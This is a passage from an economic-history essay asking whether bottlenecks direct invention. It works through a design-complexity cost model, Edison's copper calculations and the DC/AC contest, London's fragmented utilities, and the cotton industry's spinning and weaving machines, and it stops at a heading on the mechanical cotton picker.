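Models of directed technical change treat the difficulty of improving an input as a given number. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, propose that some parts are harder to improve than others because changing them disturbs more of the rest. Their model contains no prices or profits. The cost of a technology is the sum of the costs of its components. In each attempt at innovation, somebody picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it. The new versions replace the old ones only if the group as a whole becomes cheaper.

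The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its present cost is c, a random draw beats it with probability c, and a successful draw halves it on average. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, and after t attempts the cost is about 1/t. When d components have to change together, a good draw for one is useless if the others come out expensive, so progress is slower:

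cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The number γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component, and equals 1 in the simple case. Halving the cost requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(γd), which is 2 when γd is 1 and 8 when γd is 3. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in studies of how costs fall as production accumulates.

In most real designs, some components affect more of their neighbours than others do. A component can become cheaper when somebody changes it or another component that affects it, and in the long run its progress depends on which of these changes disturbs the fewest parts. The component for which this minimum number is highest determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues call that component's minimum the *design complexity*, d*, and it replaces d in the formula.

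A simple example is a product with three parts that cost the same at first, with γ equal to 1. Engineers can change part A alone, but changing B also alters A, and changing C alters both A and B. The easiest way to make A cheaper therefore involves one part, while B takes two and C takes three, so d* is 3. Ignoring constant factors, a thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the cost of A to a thousandth, of B to about a thirtieth and of C to a tenth. C's share of the total cost rises from a third to about three quarters, even though random choice gave every part the same number of attempts.

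If engineers in this example devoted every attempt to C, they would reach any given cost for it in a third of the time. This supports the speed claim, at least if attempts can simply be multiplied. But each further halving of C's cost would still take eight times as many attempts in total. If they instead redesigned the product so that changing C disturbed only B, each halving would take four times as many. Over a long enough period, loosening the connections between parts helps more than concentrating on the slowest one. The naval architects' armoured citadel was a similar solution.

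In the model, if one component is much harder to improve than the rest, the total cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, because improvements to that component are rare but large. If several components are equally slow to improve, the cost falls steadily. A flat stretch in a historical performance record is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped working on a bottleneck, or that the bottleneck is permanent.

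The inventors in the model choose at random, so it cannot support the claim that bottlenecks direct invention. McNerney and colleagues accept that a designer who knows some science and remembers past attempts should do better. They also note that γ is hard to measure separately, so slow improvement in a technology could be due to either a complicated design or components that are inherently hard to improve.

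Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the main prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They could not map the connections inside each technology, so they counted six words and word roots in its most-cited patents, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "failure", which tend to appear where one part causes trouble for another. Aircraft patents used these words most and CT scanner patents least. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation, a respectable share for such a crude measure. But the count reflects the average amount of interaction in a technology, so it does not test the more specific prediction that the single worst-connected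 component determines the rate of improvement.

### Parts that cannot be improved

Both models assume that every part can be improved. In Acemoglu's, a pound spent on research always brings some progress on either input, and in the design-complexity model costs can keep falling towards zero. But when a part approaches a physical limit, as armour did in the sixteenth century, more research on it brings less and less improvement, however high the price of what it makes.

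People can then relieve the shortage in other ways, such as moving workers to the lagging part. The distinction between complements and substitutes matters here too. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), labour moves towards the product that has fallen behind if the two products are complements and away from it if they are substitutes.

Firms can also replace the lagging input. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements but assume that within each task a machine can fully replace a person. A firm automates a task once the machine becomes cheaper. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would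 have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. On this account, most of the growth came from moving tasks to the faster-improving input, and comparatively little from improving the slower one. The estimate relies on a list of automated tasks they compiled by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". They also assume, rather than show, that firms automate the tasks where labour is expensive.

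Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, give a reason to expect something like that assumption to hold when workers choose their own AI tools. In their model, a worker adopts a tool if it helps with the tasks where a little more output would add most to the whole job, which need not be the tasks that take the most time. A lawyer who spends most of the week drafting, but whose cases are held up by legal research, may gain more from a modest research tool than from an excellent drafting one. The drafting tool could even outperform the lawyer and still not be worth the time it takes to supervise. This applies Timmer's point about implied prices to one person's work, but it concerns which tools people adopt. The model takes the tools as given and leaves open whether developers would respond by building better ones for the tasks where output is scarce.

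## Electric power: Hughes's case history of direct and alternating current

Economic models give reasons why inventors might favour a lagging input, but they don't describe actual inventors. Hughes's history of electrification describes many, and follows one industry through a long series of lags, from the first commercial lamps to national power grids.

In his 1987 essay on large technological systems, as Geels (2004) summarizes it, Hughes counts manufacturers, investment banks, university courses and laws among the components of an electrical system, along with generators and transmission lines. Any of these can become a reverse salient.

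Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, list the overlapping phases that Hughes thought such systems pass through. Somebody invents and develops the system, others carry it to new places, and it grows. It then gathers *momentum* and takes on a *style* that reflects local geography, law and culture. Reverse salients matter most during growth. If conservative inventions cannot correct one, somebody may start a rival system. In Hughes's words, "radical inventions inaugurate new systems" (quoted in Zachary 2015).

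Momentum is the tendency of a large system to continue in the direction it has already taken. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of the 1983 book, attributes this to engineers who have learned one way of doing things, factories that make parts for it, and investors who have put their money into it.

### Edison's filament and the price of copper

Edison began work on electric lighting in 1878. In his MIT lecture *Creating Open Systems*, Hughes reconstructed how Edison might have reasoned. Edison's competitors, the gas companies, supplied a whole city from a central plant, so he planned to do the same with electricity. His customers would want to light one lamp without lighting the others, so he had to connect the lamps in parallel, with each adding its own current to the total in the cables. The cables would be copper, and Hughes concluded that the cost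 of copper was the reverse salient.

Edison needed only two laws of physics to turn this into a critical problem. By Joule's law, a cable wastes power in proportion to its resistance and to the square of the current. Thicker cables would have less resistance but use more copper, so Edison needed to reduce the current. A lamp's power is its current times its voltage, so it can run on less current if the voltage rises to match. By Ohm's law, resistance is voltage divided by current, so Edison needed a high-resistance filament to keep down the price of the copper. The best he could get was about 100 ohms. A lamp with this filament took 1 amp at 100 volts, or 100 watts, and gave about as much light as a gas lamp.

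Hughes called this a hypothesis because he had found nothing in Edison's notebooks to confirm it. In the American Heritage interview, he identified a different reverse salient, the filament's short life. When Edison's backers gave New York's councilmen a banquet by electric light, it had to end within an hour and 35 minutes because the lamps would not burn any longer. Both problems were real, but a historian who chooses one of them as the reverse salient does so with hindsight.

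If the reconstruction is right, Edison identified the copper problem before he had a working system. That would mean a bottleneck can direct invention before anyone runs into it, as long as someone can calculate where it will be.

### How much copper a line needs

The calculation is short. Suppose that a station delivers power P to lamps at distance D and voltage V. The current is P/V, and it flows out along one wire and back along another, so the total length of wire is 2D. If each wire has cross-section A and copper has resistivity r, the resistance of the line is 2rD/A. Let the company accept a loss equal to a fixed fraction f of the power it delivers. Then

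(P/V)² × 2rD/A = fP, which gives A = 2rDP/(fV²)

The volume of copper is the length of the wire times its cross-section:

copper = 2D × A = 4rPD²/(fV²)

Doubling the distance quadruples the copper needed, because the wires must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the copper to 1% of the original amount.

For a lamp of fixed power, V² is proportional to the filament's resistance, so by the same formula the copper needed for each lamp is inversely proportional to that resistance. A 1-ohm filament, running at 10 amps and 10 volts, would have needed 100 times as much copper as Edison's.

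The table gives the weight of copper for 1,000 lamps of 100 watts, all at the far end of the line, with a loss of 10%.

| Distance | Voltage | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 100 | 158 tonnes |
| 2 miles | 100 | 631 tonnes |
| 1 mile | 1,000 | 1.6 tonnes |
| 10 miles | 1,000 | 158 tonnes |
| 10 miles | 10,000 | 1.6 tonnes |

Real networks needed less copper, since most of the lamps were nearer to the station, but the proportions are the same. A company that raises the voltage in proportion to the distance needs no extra copper. The formula is practically the same for direct current, which flows one way, and alternating current, which reverses many times a second, so the saving comes from the higher voltage rather than the type of current.

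The formula also provides the independent measure of the lag that a fair test of the direction claim needs.

### Stretching the reach of direct current

Edison's first central station in New York opened at Pearl Street in 1882 and supplied direct current at 110 volts. He would not go higher because higher voltages made the light unsteady and shocks more dangerous. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (1992) puts the economic limit of supply at this voltage at about a mile. This limit mattered little while the stations were small pilot projects, but it became a serious problem once people further uptown wanted electric light and the supply companies found they had to cover larger areas to make a profit.

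Edison had already separated the cables into feeders and mains, which cut the copper required by about 87% compared with his earlier plan. Feeders carried current from the station to points around the district, and customers connected to the mains between those points. The voltage could fall considerably along a feeder because the station could compensate for the drop, but it had to stay nearly constant along the mains.

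Edison then introduced the three-wire system. He put two 110-volt generators in series, so that the outer wires were 220 volts apart, and ran a third wire from the point between the generators. He connected half the lamps between the middle wire and one outer wire, and the rest between the middle wire and the other outer wire. Each lamp still received 110 volts, although the power travelled at 220. If the two halves drew the same current, the middle wire carried none.

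Doubling the voltage reduces the copper in the outer wires to a quarter of the two-wire total, or an eighth for each wire. A middle wire of the same size adds another eighth, bringing the total to three eighths, or 37.5%. John Hopkinson devised the same arrangement independently in Britain, as one would expect if the same lag directed both men's work.

Because the copper needed per lamp increases with the square of the distance, even this saving extended the reach by only 63% for the same amount of copper. The 1992 article gives the three-wire system's maximum reach as about six miles. By the formula, a six-mile three-wire line would need 13.5 times as much copper per lamp as a one-mile two-wire line, so few companies can have gone that far.

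Other engineers tried using a distant station to charge batteries in series at a high voltage, so that customers could draw from them at a low one, but batteries were expensive and wasted energy. A high-voltage motor driving a low-voltage generator also reduced the voltage, but it required moving machinery in every substation. Customers could also avoid the cables by installing their own generators. By 1886 Edison's company had built 702 of these isolated plants and only 58 central stations, partly because it was easier to persuade one customer than a whole district.

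Most of these remedies were conservative inventions in Hughes's sense, and together they saved a great deal of copper. But none gave companies a cheap way to use high voltage in the cables and low voltage in the lamps.

### Alternating current and its missing parts

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. It consists of two coils of wire placed close together. When the current in one coil changes, it causes a current in the other, and the coils' voltages are in proportion to their numbers of turns. Alternating current works because it changes all the time, whereas a steady direct current has no such effect. A station could therefore send out alternating current at 1,000 volts and reduce it to 100 at the customer's door, using a transformer with a tenth as many turns in the second coil as in the first.

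European firms produced the first commercial transformers in the 1880s. George Westinghouse, who had made his name with railway brakes, had the inventor William Stanley develop a system for the American market and installed the first such system in Buffalo in 1886. Hedges (1888) reported in *Central-Station Electric Lighting* that one London company had already put up 70 miles of overhead wire and was supplying customers miles from its station, which he credited to the transformer.

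Edison's companies stayed away from alternating current and, from 1887, fought it in what became known as the battle of the systems, largely through propaganda about safety. Edison's laboratory electrocuted dogs, calves and horses to show how dangerous the new current was. High voltages were more dangerous, but this work did nothing to help direct current travel further. Edison's companies suffered most from direct current's limited range, yet they put some of their laboratory's effort into discrediting alternating current, which solved that problem. A test of whether bottlenecks direct invention therefore depends on whose effort is counted.

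Alternating current systems also had gaps, including the lack of a suitable meter. Edison's meter measured consumption by how much zinc the current moved between two plates in a jar of solution. Alternating current moves the zinc back and forth, so this meter could not measure it. Oliver Shallenberger, an engineer at Westinghouse, produced a working substitute in 1888.

The lack of an alternating-current motor was more serious, because without one a supply company could sell power for lighting but not for factories. Direct-current motors worked well enough, although their commutator, a rotating switch that keeps reversing the current in the coils, wore out and slipped out of alignment. Attempts to build a comparable motor for the new alternating-current lighting circuits failed, partly because the current alternated so rapidly.

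According to *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024), Nikola Tesla and the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris independently invented the solution in 1886–87. Their induction motor uses two or more alternating currents that peak at slightly different moments, an arrangement called *polyphase*. Together the currents produce a rotating magnetic field that drags the motor's moving part around without a commutator.

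Westinghouse bought Tesla's patent in 1888. His engineers could not turn it into a useful product, and he suspended the work in 1890 because the company was short of money. By then the German firm AEG and the Swiss firm Oerlikon had built induction motors that could compete with direct-current ones. In 1891 they sent polyphase power 111 miles, from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, at a time when most lines were shorter than five miles. Westinghouse resumed work after this demonstration and had a full system in 1892. *Electric Transmission of Water Power* (Adams, 1906) lists lines of 65 miles to Butte and 83 miles to Los Angeles, and one of more than 200 miles.

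The lack of a motor clearly attracted money and engineers, since Westinghouse paid for a patent on the part his system lacked. It is less clear that it prompted the original idea. Tesla recalled in his autobiography that he had thought of the motor in 1882, while trying to get rid of the commutator, and at that time no company was selling alternating-current lighting that needed a motor. Similarly, strikes in the textile industry seem to have made people work harder on machines they already had in mind.

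The suspension in 1890 also slightly supports the speed claim, because a company that owned the key patent fell behind rivals that kept working. But Wise gives another reason it fell behind. Polyphase design depended on electromagnetic theory that European universities taught widely and American ones had barely begun to teach, so the quality of the engineers may have mattered as much as the amount of work they did.

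### The rotary converter

In May 1893 the company building a power station at Niagara Falls announced that it would use polyphase current. The choice had not been obvious three years earlier, when the company held a competition for ways to transmit the power. The suggestions included wire cables, water pressure and compressed air, the method Westinghouse himself recommended.

Even a complete alternating-current system could not serve users who needed direct current. Street railways ran on direct current because, as *Rotary Converter Power Technology* explains, varying the voltage and current gave good control over the motors' speed. Electrochemical works needed it too, including the first customer for Niagara's power, an aluminium maker less than a mile from the falls. In the early twentieth century, electrochemical plants used more of Niagara's power than the city of Buffalo did.

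The remedy already existed. Engineers knew that an alternating-current motor could drive a direct-current generator, and in 1887 the inventor Charles Bradley combined the two in one machine, the *rotary converter*. A company could now generate power at one large station, send it as high-voltage alternating current to substations, and convert it there for existing railways and city networks. Bicycle makers had also found an existing remedy, the oil-tube drill, in the gun industry. As with the induction motor, the basic invention came early, and the lag later led Benjamin Lamme at Westinghouse and Charles Steinmetz at General Electric to improve it.

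The economists David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call the converter a *gateway technology*, meaning one that connects otherwise incompatible subsystems. With it, owners could keep using their direct-current equipment, which removed a strong reason to oppose the new system. But they no longer needed direct-current power stations, so alternating current could take over generation and transmission without customers first having to replace all their equipment. David and Bunn argue that the converter played an important part in the spread of alternating current in America between 1890 and 1910, and in the eventual displacement of direct current.

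In their reading, small events and the timing of the converter shaped an outcome that engineers and historians have often attributed to technical superiority. The patenting of the converter was one such event. Bradley's attorney told him that the machine was too obvious to patent, but the attorney's law partner applied anyway and succeeded. The patent eventually passed to General Electric, and Westinghouse discovered that its rival owned the rights to a machine that Lamme had been improving. General Electric's ownership must have affected who profited from conversion, but it probably had less effect on whether conversion happened, because a separate motor and generator could do the same work at a higher cost.

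The copper formula suggests that chance could have played only a limited part. Bringing water power to a city 80 miles away required a high voltage, and in the 1890s only alternating current offered a cheap way to raise and lower the voltage. Direct current had no inherent disadvantage over long distances. In a company interview, a GE engineer described how high-voltage direct current returned once mercury-arc valves, and later semiconductor devices called thyristors, could convert it. The summary of *Networks of Power* says that suitable breakthroughs could have kept direct current going, but they came decades too late for Edison.

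Direct current lasted longer than one would expect from the battle of the systems. The trade journals surveyed in the 1992 article show that alternating current had little impact on commercial supply before the late 1890s, and that direct current was still common in the first two decades of the twentieth century. Momentum, in Hughes's sense, slowed the replacement of direct current even after alternating current had overcome most of its own lags.

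A single case history, however detailed, cannot show how often this pattern occurs. Hughes chose an industry that grew enormously, and Sovacool and colleagues warn that theories of large systems may give too much weight to successful coordination and too little to conflict and failure. The case does show how the process can work, from the calculation that defines a problem to the purchase of a patent that might solve it. Hughes also partly offset the weakness of a single case by comparing cities that had access to the same technology.

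### London's local authorities

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with several large power stations. Hughes contrasts it with greater London, which had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 10 frequencies and 24 distribution voltages. A Londoner could use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, work in an office and read at home. Power there was expensive, and people used little of it.

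Hughes found that the cause was political rather than technical. British physics was excellent, the universities taught electrical engineering about as well as those in Germany and America, and London's small stations were well designed. But vestries, parishes and counties controlled supply within boundaries that often dated from the Middle Ages, and they could not easily regulate or buy a system that had its power station in one district and its customers in another. Hedges had complained in 1888 that the governing law, an Act of 1882, was known as a "boa-constrictor".

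The Deptford power station shows how little a technical solution could achieve by itself. Sebastian Ferranti built it outside London in 1888 to supply a million lamps at 10,000 volts. At that voltage the cost of copper was no longer much of an obstacle. But the local authorities preferred their own small systems, and without their districts Ferranti could not reach the market he needed. From the authorities' point of view nothing was lagging, and who gets to define a lag is itself disputed.

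Hughes's *Managing Change* follows the consulting engineer Charles Merz, who spent two decades trying to unify Britain's electricity supply. Parliament refused him the powers for a London scheme in 1904–05. The First World War gave him a better argument, and in 1917 a committee he led told the government that Britain needed regional supply to compete with other industrial countries. Hughes thought it usually took something as drastic as a war to break a system's momentum, but this war was not enough, and the law Parliament passed in 1919 left cooperation voluntary and achieved little. Parliament did not authorize a national grid until 1926, after another committee had reported that Britain used less electricity per person than Shanghai.

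The lack of a motor had held up alternating current for about five years, whereas 44 years passed between the Acts of 1882 and 1926. For most of that time engineers knew what they wanted to build. Efforts to correct the lag went into reports and lobbying, and more research on generators or cables would hardly have shortened the delay. Lloyd George had told Merz years earlier that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

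Newcastle helps test this explanation because it had the same Parliament and engineering profession as London. By 1914 Merz had helped give the surrounding region one of the most economical electricity supplies in the western world. But his father had helped found the local power company, and directors of the region's engineering firms, railway and banks regularly visited the family home. London's utilities had to deal with dozens of separate authorities, and Merz had no comparable circle of friends there.

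## Spinning and weaving in Britain: the standard case checked against the record

The standard example of a technological imbalance comes from the British cotton industry. Making cloth takes two main steps. Spinners twist loose fibre into yarn, and weavers pass one set of threads (the *weft*) over and under another set stretched along the loom (the *warp*).

In the usual account, John Kay started the sequence in 1733 by patenting the flying shuttle, which let a weaver throw the weft across the loom by pulling a cord. Weavers then used up yarn faster than spinners could make it. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of about 1766 relieved the shortage by letting one person spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which drew out the fibre between rollers, followed in 1769. Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined features of both machines, came in 1779. Yarn became so plentiful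 that weavers could not keep up, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom.

O'Brien's *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production* traces this account to Victorian biographies of Cartwright and Crompton and to Thomas Ellison's 1886 history of the cotton trade. Earlier historians had described the same machines but had not linked them so explicitly. Ellison wrote that the shuttle let a weaver make twice as much cloth in the same time, and much of the account depends on that figure.

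### Spinners per weaver

Before spinning machines, it took up to three spinners to keep one weaver supplied, according to the encyclopaedia article *Spinning jenny*. Other workers first carded the cotton (combed out the fibres) and twisted it into a coarse thread. The article gives a ratio of three carders to each spinner, but John Holker, a Lancashire man who became a French industrial inspector, reported in 1755 that one person prepared cotton for every three spinners. On Holker's ratio, a weaver depended on about four other people.

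O'Brien estimates that the shuttle raised a weaver's output by about 30% for broadcloth and only 10% to 17% for narrower cloths, and most Lancashire cottons were narrow. On those figures, a cotton weaver who adopted the shuttle needed about 3.3 to 3.5 spinners, compared with six if the shuttle had doubled output.

The jenny made a much bigger difference. In 1786 a Barcelona workshop that used 36-spindle jennies but prepared its cotton by hand had five preparatory workers for every four spinners. At Holker's ratio, those five would have kept 15 hand spinners busy. If the Barcelona workers prepared cotton as fast as Lancashire carders, four jenny spinners did the work of 15 hand spinners.

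| Equipment | Spinners per weaver | Preparatory workers per weaver |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel, ordinary shuttle | 3 | 1 |
| Spinning wheel, flying shuttle as Ellison described it | 6 | 2 |
| Spinning wheel, flying shuttle on narrow cloth | 3.3–3.5 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 36-spindle jenny, flying shuttle on narrow cloth | about 0.9 | 1.1–1.2 |

With the jenny, preparing the fibre took more workers than spinning it. Workshops installed machines for cleaning, carding and coarse spinning alongside their jennies. This fits Rosenberg's theory better than the supposed link between shuttle and jenny does, because the new machines came within a few years and were used in the same workshops. Mechanical carding was not entirely new, however, since Lewis Paul had patented a carding machine in 1748.

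Spinning continued to require fewer workers. By the early 1780s one worker could operate a jenny with 80 spindles, and *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) describes how manufacturers kept improving spinning machines long after their invention. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) recounts how factories destroyed hand spinning as an occupation by the end of the century.

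### The shuttle spread too slowly

Weavers first used Kay's shuttle for bays, a kind of woollen cloth. The cotton industry hardly used it before about 1750, and Lancashire's cotton weavers still made little use of it when Hargreaves built the jenny. In *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning, 1835*, the historian wrote that until 1760 the machines of the English cotton industry were nearly as simple as those of India. The shuttle therefore could not have done much to make yarn scarce before the jenny.

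Inventors also began to work on spinning earlier than the usual account implies. Kay developed a machine for spinning and dressing worsted, a wool yarn, three years before he patented the shuttle. In 1738 Paul, who worked with the craftsman John Wyatt, patented a machine that spun with rollers. Few cotton weavers can have owned a flying shuttle by then. Several mechanics developed roller spinning over the next three decades before Arkwright made it profitable. O'Brien doubts that Arkwright should count as its inventor.

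Tesla's motor has a similar history, since he thought of it before any electricity supply company needed one. A shortage of yarn may help explain why roller spinning succeeded commercially in the 1770s and not in the 1740s, but 30 years of work on the mechanism may also help explain it.

### What the patents show

*Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800* (Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien, 1992) is the most systematic test, because it classified inventions instead of just counting them. It found that the nature of invention changed in the 1790s. Until then, the industry had grown mainly because manufacturers offered a wider variety of cloth to a growing home market. An inventor who devised a new mixture of yarns was not trying to relieve a shortage of spinners or weavers.

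*Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, a companion paper by O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, describes the wider project. They gathered information on some 2,500 inventors from patents, the records of bodies that sponsored invention, and industrial histories. They sorted the inventions by stage of production and by whether each was a new product or a new process, and noted the benefits the inventors claimed. If imbalances had directed invention, inventions should have clustered first in spinning and then in weaving, but the three researchers found no such clusters in the eighteenth century.

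According to O'Brien, 46% of recorded textile inventions between 1720 and 1733 aimed to save labour in preparing or spinning fibre. The share fell to 23% in the 20 years after Kay's patent, when the usual account predicts an increase.

These percentages are less decisive than they look. Britain granted only 34 textile patents between 1725 and 1749, so each percentage probably rests on a few dozen inventions at most. The count also gives every invention the same weight, so Hargreaves's jenny counts the same as another patent of that year, for hosiery adapted to people with rheumatism and gout. The figures do rule out a response to the shuttle's invention, but cotton weavers had barely adopted the shuttle by 1753, so inventors could still have been responding to a yarn shortage in the 1760s.

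Total patent numbers also give no evidence that inventors turned towards textiles as a whole. Textile patents rose from 34 in 1725–49 to 236 in 1775–99 and 1,509 in 1825–49, but they made up about 19% of all patents in each period. Sullivan (1995), in *Patent Counts and Textile Invention*, disputed the 1992 study because he had found that patenting accelerated during the eighteenth century. His argument is mainly about how fast invention grew rather than which stage of production it served.

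The inventions that did cluster followed a breakthrough. In the four years after Arkwright patented a combined carding and spinning system in 1775, 15 more spinning machines appeared. Inventors made 16 improvements to Cartwright's first power loom within a decade. The loom improvements also fit the claim that bottlenecks direct invention, because weaving was by then the lagging step. But the spinning machines of the late 1770s are harder to explain as a response to scarce yarn, since the jenny and the water frame were already in use. A working machine seems to have attracted inventors by showing them what was possible and profitable.

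The inventors also changed. O'Brien and colleagues found that eighteenth-century inventors came from outside the textile trades much more often than their successors, although information on most of them is incomplete. Nineteenth-century inventors mostly worked in the industry and made modest improvements to solve well-defined problems. They resemble Rosenberg's engineers, who start from problems in their own plant. His theory may therefore explain improvements to textile machines better than it explains the first machines.

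### Did a shortage of spinners lead to the jenny?

Spinners could have been scarce for reasons unrelated to the shuttle. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain but not elsewhere, and he links the timing of the jenny to a rise in spinners' pay.

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, tested this with account books, poor-law records and other evidence of what spinners produced and earned. They found that spinning paid badly and that wages did not rise substantially before the jenny or the water frame. They also criticized the Craig Muldrew estimates that Allen relied on, several of which come from pamphlets written to promote one branch of the cloth trade over another. Muldrew gave a rate of 3 pence a pound for 1588, but they found only 1.4 or 2 pence in the document he cited.

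Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that Humphries and Schneider's data provide little evidence about the incentive to mechanize, and offered new evidence for his own estimates. In response, they pointed out that he had now dropped a figure of 12 pence a day for the early 1760s, which had been the high point of his series, just before the spinning inventions.

Most of this evidence concerns wool and flax, as O'Brien (2019) notes in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, and little of it comes from Lancashire. Piece rates for Lancashire cotton do seem to have risen. Spinners earned more per pound for finer yarn, and the premium for each step in fineness rose from 0.75 pence in the 1680s to about 1 penny around 1750 and 1.25 pence by 1769. Allen may therefore be wrong about British spinners in general but partly right about Lancashire cotton spinners, who mattered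 most for the jenny.

Weavers in Hargreaves's district had particular difficulty getting cotton spun. He was a weaver at Oswaldtwistle, near Blackburn, where worsted manufacturers competed for the same spinners. The local speciality was Blackburn greys, a cloth with a linen warp and a cotton weft, made for printing. From about 1750 its manufacturers gave weavers raw cotton and left them to get it spun. A small machine that a weaver's children could work at home suited this problem well.

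Makers of striped and checked cloth had an easier way to save on cotton yarn, because they could replace some of it with cheaper linen. Blackburn greys needed equal amounts of each, since linen took the dye badly and a higher proportion of it would have spoiled the print. In the economic models' terms, cotton and linen were substitutes in stripes and checks but close to perfect complements in greys, and the jenny came from a district that made greys. No statement by Hargreaves about his motives survives to confirm the connection, but the jenny's origin in that district is better evidence for the direction claim than anything in the story of the shuttle.

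O'Brien prefers another hypothesis, which he admits is equally untested. Lancashire had plenty of poorly paid women who could spin cotton weft, but they could not make yarn strong enough for warp. Manufacturers therefore imported linen warps from Ireland, and wars in the 1740s and 1750s made the supply unreliable. If he is right, the main problem was yarn quality, not the number of spinners. The water frame addressed this problem because its tightly twisted yarn was suitable for warp, while the early jenny spun only weft.

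A shortage also had to make the machine profitable, and the jenny was not profitable everywhere. Humphries and Schneider cite a 2011 paper by Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese that questions Allen's calculations of the jenny's profitability. In France, the jenny needed better-prepared cotton than spinners normally used, and for coarse yarn the extra preparation cancelled out the saving. Of 40 jennies distributed at Noyon in the 1780s, only six were in use by 1789. Lancashire spinners already prepared their cotton carefully and spun finer yarn, so the jenny suited them.

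The claim that inventors cared about profit is less controversial. Bottomley, in *Patenting in England, Scotland and Ireland during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852*, examined when inventors extended their patents to Scotland and Ireland, and concluded that they responded to commercial opportunities. But as Rosenberg said of profit in general, the profit motive does not explain why they chose one problem over another.

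### Weaving after Cartwright's loom

Cartwright's loom was more plausibly a response to the previous invention than the jenny was. By his daughter's account, which O'Brien quotes, Cartwright, a clergyman, was dining with some Manchester manufacturers at an inn in Matlock in 1784. One of them feared that Arkwright's machines would soon make more yarn than British weavers could use, and that foreigners would weave the surplus cheaply. Cartwright suggested weaving by machine, which the manufacturers called impossible. He cited a chess-playing automaton then on show, which concealed a human player, and went home to build a loom.

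If the story is accurate, Cartwright took his problem from an expected bottleneck, much as Edison may have taken his from the cost of copper. But the manufacturers knew more about the bottleneck than Cartwright did, yet they dismissed the idea instead of looking for a machine.

The early power loom could not replace many weavers because someone still had to stiffen the warp with paste by hand during weaving. This took away most of the loom's advantage until inventors produced separate machines for the job, after which one weaver could mind two looms. Fear of the machine was also an obstacle. Two brothers near Manchester contracted for 400 of Cartwright's looms, but their mill burned down after he had installed 24, and a local newspaper suspected arson.

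According to an 1823 account reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook, there were about 2,000 steam looms around Manchester and Stockport in 1818, 33 years after the first patent. There were 5,732 in the same area by 1821 and at least 10,000 in Great Britain by 1823. The table lists such counts beside the statistician G. H. Wood's estimates of the number of cotton handloom weavers, which historians often use.

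| Date | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1806 | few | 184,000 |
| About 1820 | 5,732 around Manchester (1821) | 240,000 |
| About 1830 | 50,000 to 80,000 (1829) | 240,000 |
| 1850 | 250,000 | 43,000 |

Hand weavers therefore did most of the additional weaving for more than a generation. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes an official investigator who was surprised in 1840 at how many hand looms were still at work.

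Weavers' pay suggests how long weaving held back the industry. In one series, a handloom weaver earned 26 shillings and 8 pence a week in the years up to 1804, enough to buy 100 pounds of flour. Pay fell to 20 shillings in 1804–11 and to 6 shillings and 4 pence in 1825–32, enough for 38 pounds of flour. If weavers had remained scarce, manufacturers would have had to pay them more, so the shortage had probably eased within about 20 years of Cartwright's patent. The power loom can't have been the reason, because *The Industrial Revolution* describes it as still in its infancy in 1813, when 10,000 distressed weavers went on strike.

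Recruiting more hand weavers eased the bottleneck. A hand loom fitted into a cottage, and people could learn to weave plain cloth fairly quickly. The population was growing fast, and women, children and Irish migrants took up the work. Recruitment was also easier in weaving than it had been in spinning. By Holker's ratio, each additional weaver had required about four more people to prepare and spin the cotton by hand. Once machines made the yarn, adding the same amount of cloth required little more than the weaver. This may partly explain why spinning moved to machines so much sooner than weaving.

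The relief claim therefore holds up well for spinning, where machines ended the shortage of yarn, but poorly for weaving, where they arrived in large numbers only after the shortage of weavers was over. Relieving that shortage with cheap hand weavers also weakened the incentive to buy power looms, because manufacturers could save less by switching to them.

O'Brien calls the challenge-and-response account "vacuous", partly because it does not explain why some responses take so much longer than others. The power loom's slow start is not clear evidence against the speed claim. Sixteen improvements in ten years did not make the loom widely useful, but weavers' pay was so low that manufacturers had little reason to hurry, and it is impossible to tell whether more engineers would have produced a good loom sooner. Richard Roberts, who later designed the self-acting mule, brought out a commercially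 successful iron-framed version in 1822, when hand weavers' pay had already been falling for nearly 20 years.

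## Bottlenecks that lasted for decades despite sustained research

The power loom took 37 years to become a commercial success, and some other lags have lasted much longer. Rosenberg considered only solvable problems, so a test of the relief claim also has to include obvious problems that attracted effort but stayed unsolved for decades. Cotton picking, wool combing, electric-car batteries, fusion power and nuclear waste are all examples, though they stayed unsolved for different reasons.

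### The mechanical cotton picker

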